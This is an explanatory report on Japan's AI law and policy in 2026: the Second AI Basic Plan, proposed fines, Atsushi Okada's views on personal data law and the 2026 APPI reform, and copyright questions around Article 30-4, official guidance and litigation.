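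The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July 2026. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) calls for more agile use of Article 16 and for continuous review of AI-related systems, "including the AI Act". Its reasons include AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves, and the danger of autonomous cyberattacks. The Headquarters is to gather information on incidents and technical trends and use it to prompt ministries to review their own rules. The plan also promises more places where people harmed by AI can get advice.

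The plan includes both of Okada's main requests from April, but he was not alone in making them. Ikegai had told the same meeting that the government needed to keep improving the Act. The plan names the ministries responsible for each governance measure, as Okada had wanted in November, but gives almost no dates.

These documents also don't show whether the June argument works in practice. Okada's April remarks and the plan's governance section both recommend better use of the investigative power, but neither describes a completed investigation or how a company responded to one.

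### Plans for fines

The government is now considering fines for businesses that neglect safeguards against cyberattacks, or that do not comply with official investigations and orders to correct problems, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report relayed by iNews24 (2026) in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진*. Ministers and experts held the first meeting of a new council on AI and digital reform on 22 October 2026. The article mentions criticism that the present Act is ineffective because it has no penalties. In a June opinion, Ochiai and other members of the Regulatory Reform Council had also asked for stronger enforcement so that companies compete on equal terms.

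Fines for ignoring an investigation could fit the June argument. The speaker was concerned that officials hesitate to punish conduct when nobody is sure whether it is wrong. Refusing to answer an official request is much less ambiguous, even if the product under investigation is in a grey area. Japan could therefore penalise refusal and still let officials look into unclear cases without accusing anyone of an offence. Companies may bring in their lawyers and answer more guardedly once a fine is possible, but officials' hesitation over unclear cases is little reason to let companies refuse altogether.

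The government intends to settle its reform principles by the end of 2026. An expert panel under the new council first met on 24 November and is due to meet again on 3 December. The panel's two main subjects are how far AI may do work reserved for licensed professionals and who is liable for contracts that AI agents make, according to *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

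## What does Okada say about personal data and copyright in generative AI?

Okada thinks Japan's data protection law suits AI rather badly and its copyright law suits it fairly well. In his May 2023 paper, he suggested that the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) might miss things that need regulating while keeping rules that Japan could relax. The Diet has since reformed the APPI, as he wanted. In the same paper, he found the basic idea of the Copyright Act sound but wasn't sure Japan was getting the benefits it had hoped for. He would leave individual copyright disputes to the courts.

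### Consent for sharing data

A business generally needs a person's consent before it gives their personal data to anyone else. Okada questioned whether one consent rule could suit every case. He also doubted how far lawyers could go on reaching sensible results by stretching the law's terms. His paper lists four:

- "Personal data" means information organised in a searchable database, so a loose document that mentions someone may fall outside the rule.
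- "Provision" does not include storing data with a cloud company that never handles the contents.
- "Entrustment" lets a business pass data to a contractor without consent, but the contractor can't use it for purposes of its own, such as training its own model.
- "Consent" can be read loosely, for example by inferring it from general terms of service.

If a shop pastes customers' emails into another company's chatbot, whether it needs their consent may depend on whether the emails come from a database and on what the chatbot company does with them. What the chatbot company does with them matters to the customers, but whether the emails come from a database has little to do with the risk they face.

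### Illnesses on public web pages

The APPI is stricter about sensitive information, which includes medical history, criminal records and race. A business usually needs consent even to acquire it. Exceptions include information that the person, a public body or a news organisation has already published.

Suppose a company scrapes millions of public pages to train a chatbot. On one page a woman blogs about her diabetes, on another a newspaper reports a politician's surgery, and on a third someone writes that a neighbour has cancer. The company may collect the first two pages, but it needs the neighbour's consent to collect the third. It can't realistically get that consent, because it doesn't know the page exists until it has collected it.

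A week after Okada's paper, the Personal Information Protection Commission offered a practical answer to this problem in a warning to OpenAI. It told the company to try to avoid collecting sensitive information, to reduce whatever it collected anyway, and to delete or anonymise any it found before building a training dataset. In effect, the commission accepted that OpenAI would collect some sensitive information, although the statute makes no such allowance.

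### False statements about people

Okada's third example was false personal information in a model's output. The chatbot might falsely tell users that the man with cancer also has a criminal conviction. Under the APPI, businesses should try to keep personal data accurate, and people can demand that a company correct the data it holds on them. These rules work best for records, but a model has no entry for the man that the company could look up and change, and the false claim may appear only in reply to certain questions. Okada asked whether Japan needed to deal with this but did not propose a remedy.

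He did suggest that general principles might fill gaps in the rules and their enforcement, and encourage companies to govern themselves. He named accuracy, data minimisation, data protection by design and by default, and privacy impact assessments, all of which are familiar from European law. He didn't work through a case, but it is easy to see what they would mean for the scraping company:

- Minimisation: it would filter out pages about identifiable people's health before training.
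- Protection by design: it would build that filter, and a block on answers about private individuals' illnesses, from the start.
- Protection by default: it would leave users' chats out of training unless they agreed.
- Accuracy: it would give the man a way to report the false conviction, and then stop the chatbot repeating it.
- Impact assessment: it would look for all these problems before scraping anything.

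These principles would help the man much more than a consent rule that nobody can follow, but they are vague. A company that removed 95% of the health pages couldn't be sure it had done enough, and Okada values law that makes business predictable. He cautioned that Japan would have to decide which AI problems belong in data protection law, and that any amendment would also affect businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

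### The 2026 reform

On 19 September 2025, Okada told the AI Strategy Expert Panel that he praised the draft AI Basic Plan for naming specific reforms, such as amending the APPI, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY also asked for a review of the APPI and its approach to consent.

The cabinet submitted a bill on 7 April 2026, and the upper house passed it on 10 July. According to Masayuki Watanabe's newsletter on the Diet debates (2026), written for the law firm Miyake, the most contested part is an exception for "statistics etc." The exception lets a business acquire and share personal data for that purpose without consent, even medical histories with names and addresses attached. The bill does not name generative AI, but Watanabe, Koshida, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI*, treat this exception as central to how the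 bill affects generative AI.

The exception could let the scraping company keep the page about the neighbour's cancer, depending largely on what "statistics etc." includes. Statistics normally describe groups, which is very different from a chatbot repeating one man's diagnosis. The Diet debated the risk that AI training could expose individuals, and each house attached a 14-point resolution to the law. Miyake predicts in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo21 令和8年改正法成立 衆参附帯決議* (2026) that these resolutions will strongly influence the commission's detailed rules.

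The reform also introduces administrative fines. According to PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), the APPI covers foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services. Watanabe (2026), in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*, summarizes the reform as making it easier for businesses to obtain data while letting the authorities respond more firmly to misuse. This is close to Okada's 2023 complaint that Japan might be regulating the wrong things, though nothing shows that the drafters got the idea from him.

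His third problem seems to have received less attention. Watanabe's guide has chapters on biometric data, contractors and children under 16, but none on false statements by AI.

Companies can't use the new exception yet. Watanabe (2026) explains in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo22 令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布* that some provisions, including those on penalties, start on 17 January 2027. Most of the rest must take effect within two years of the law's promulgation on 17 July 2026.

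### Why he found copyright law broadly sound

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has allowed much AI training without permission since January 2019. It lets people use a work, as far as necessary, if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the kind of work and how someone uses it.

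A subcommittee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs explained the reasoning behind the exception in *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* (2024). People pay for books and films to enjoy them. Someone who copies a painting only to test a new printer does not take away a sale, and the same is usually true of a company that copies novels so that a model can learn patterns of language. But if the company also wants the model to reproduce passages from the novels, the exception no longer applies, even if analysis is its main purpose.

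The government's advisers on this reform rejected a broad exception like American fair use in favor of several narrower ones that would be clearer but still flexible. Okada wrote only that the result seemed a reasonable balance between innovation and protection. His view of the APPI may help explain this judgment. Article 30-4 depends on what someone does with a work, whereas the consent rule he disliked depends largely on whether data has been transferred.

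### Do foreign companies benefit more?

Because of this exception, people have called Japan a "machine learning paradise". Okada asked whether it had worked as intended. He worried that Japan's AI industry was falling behind anyway, while the law helped foreign AI companies and Japan's content industry bore the losses. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ生成物と著作権について* (2023) shows that a government committee recommended in 2017 making training data easier to share in order to promote AI development in Japan, an aim the policy would have missed if foreign companies gained most.

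That would not necessarily be a reason to tighten the exception. According to the subcommittee, Japanese copyright law is more likely to apply when the program collecting training data runs on a server in Japan. A company that copies manga onto servers in California may not need Article 30-4, so a stricter rule on training could hurt developers in Japan first. Japanese law is more likely to apply to a model's output, because the subcommittee also counted sending infringing material to users in Japan as a reason to apply it.

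Yohei Sadoshima of Cork presented the creators' side to the panel in September 2025. He objected that foreign services use Japanese works freely, and said AI companies should reveal what they train on. But he also thought Japan's tradition of fan-made comics could produce the world's best AI creators, and noted that some already hesitate to publish because they fear criticism.

In November he criticized his own industry more bluntly, saying that Japanese publishers, film companies and game companies had done little beyond raising the problem while American AI companies were shaping the rules through lawsuits and other means. He wanted the state to work out a response because companies alone would be too slow, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

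### How much can official guidance settle?

In 2023 Okada asked whether guidelines should clarify parts of copyright law to prevent abuse. He warned against relying too much on guidelines of uncertain status, because the courts have the final word.

He also spoke about these issues as an expert before the agency's subcommittee, according to his firm's notice of 5 September 2023, *Atsushi Okada states his opinions regarding policy on copyright and AI*. The notice doesn't include his opinions. The subcommittee met on 26 July and 5 September that year to identify problems with generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Japanese Government Identified Issues Related to AI and Copyrights* (2023). By December its open questions included training on pirated copies and getting around technical blocks on copying, as the agency's *文化審議会著作権分科会法制度小委員会における議論の状況について* (2023) shows.

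The subcommittee published its answers in March 2024, after nearly 25,000 public comments, according to WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise*. The agency's summary, *AIと著作権に関する考え方のポイント*, gives the main ones:

- Article 30-4 does not cover further training meant to make a model reproduce creative expression from the works it learns from.
- Training on a single creator's works may also fall outside it, if the aim is to enjoy creative expression that those works share.
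- It does not cover copying that competes with present or future sales of databases prepared for analysis.
- A company that knowingly trains on pirated copies is more likely to face liability for infringement.
- If a model produces something similar to an original work, a court may infer that it relied on that work.

In July 2024 the agency added *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス* (2024), with practical steps for each group, from developers to copyright holders.

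Like Okada, the subcommittee was careful about the status of its answers, writing that they were not binding. It added that copyright concerns rights between private parties, so courts should interpret it case by case. But courts had issued hardly any judgments on generative AI, and the subcommittee did not want worried creators and companies simply to wait for them.

In September 2025, Okada again argued that courts were needed, saying that copyright disputes were increasing and that statutes and official guidance could not resolve each one. For example, when a model is trained on one illustrator's work, copyright protects the creative expression in the pictures but not the style. To tell which of these the model has taken, someone has to compare particular images and find out what the developer intended, which a guideline cannot do in advance.

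In court, though, creators struggle to prove their case, like other people harmed by AI, because they often can't tell whether a company trained on their work. Sadoshima's request for transparency therefore matters here too. Cost is another obstacle. The head of the government's intellectual property secretariat told the same meeting that the Agency for Cultural Affairs had set up an advice service and a budget to support litigation.

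Large publishers can afford to sue. In August 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun sued the American AI search company Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court, and Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun followed later that month. These cases may not settle much about training, because they concern a service that finds articles and uses them to answer questions.

A Tokyo court has already shown that judges can apply existing law to a new AI problem. In September 2026 it ruled in the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's case against TikTok over videos that he said used an AI clone of his voice, according to CNA's *Japan court rules human voice is protected in TikTok AI case* (2026). News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* reports that the court recognised performers' commercial rights over their voices for the first time. The ruling concerned publicity rights, which protect the commercial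 value of a person's identity, so it does not change Article 30-4.

### Should creators get a separate payment?

Okada's third copyright question was whether Japan should have a scheme to pay creators without anyone having to prove infringement. He wasn't sure copyright law was the right place for it, and he said Japan's existing compensation schemes had run into various problems.

He didn't name the schemes, but Japan's levy on digital recording equipment is a good example. It compensates copyright owners for private copying, but it has lagged behind changes in technology. In 2011 a court found that Toshiba did not have to pay it on DVD recorders that handled only digital broadcasts. Whoever ran an AI levy would also have to divide the money among the makers of billions of pages and pictures. Since Article 30-4 rests on the idea that analysis does not normally harm copyright owners, it would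 be hard to say what the levy was compensating them for.

Sadoshima thought some form of payment was essential and wanted a central body to handle rights for training, generation and distribution, similar to JASRAC, which licenses music for songwriters and composers. The arrangement need not be a levy, because JASRAC grants permission for uses that copyright covers. But a developer whose training falls under Article 30-4 does not legally need to buy a licence, so the body would have to offer something more, such as well-organised data or permission to reproduce characters.

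By April 2026 Okada was speaking more favourably about paying copyright owners, at least by agreement. He told the panel that creators need generative AI too, and that treating copyright owners and AI companies as simple opponents could hollow out both industries. He saw enforcing rights and licensing works as complementary, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Enforcement supports licensing because a company has little reason to pay for a licence if it can infringe without consequences. Okada wanted firmer enforcement under the AI Promotion Act, and he also wanted officials to make it easier for owners who are willing to license their work to get paid.

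Publishers have begun to prepare for such deals. In the autumn of 2026 Japan's book publishers' association released a model publishing contract that takes account of AI, according to Takano's weekly news round-up for HON.jp (2026). In November the Asahi Shimbun joined SPUR, an international coalition of news organisations that is developing common licensing standards and ways to measure how AI companies use articles. But SPUR does not negotiate licences for its members or set prices, according to the newsletter Publidia's *生成AI対策の連合体に朝日新聞が参加* (2026), so each newspaper still has to make its own deal, which is much harder for a freelance illustrator to do.
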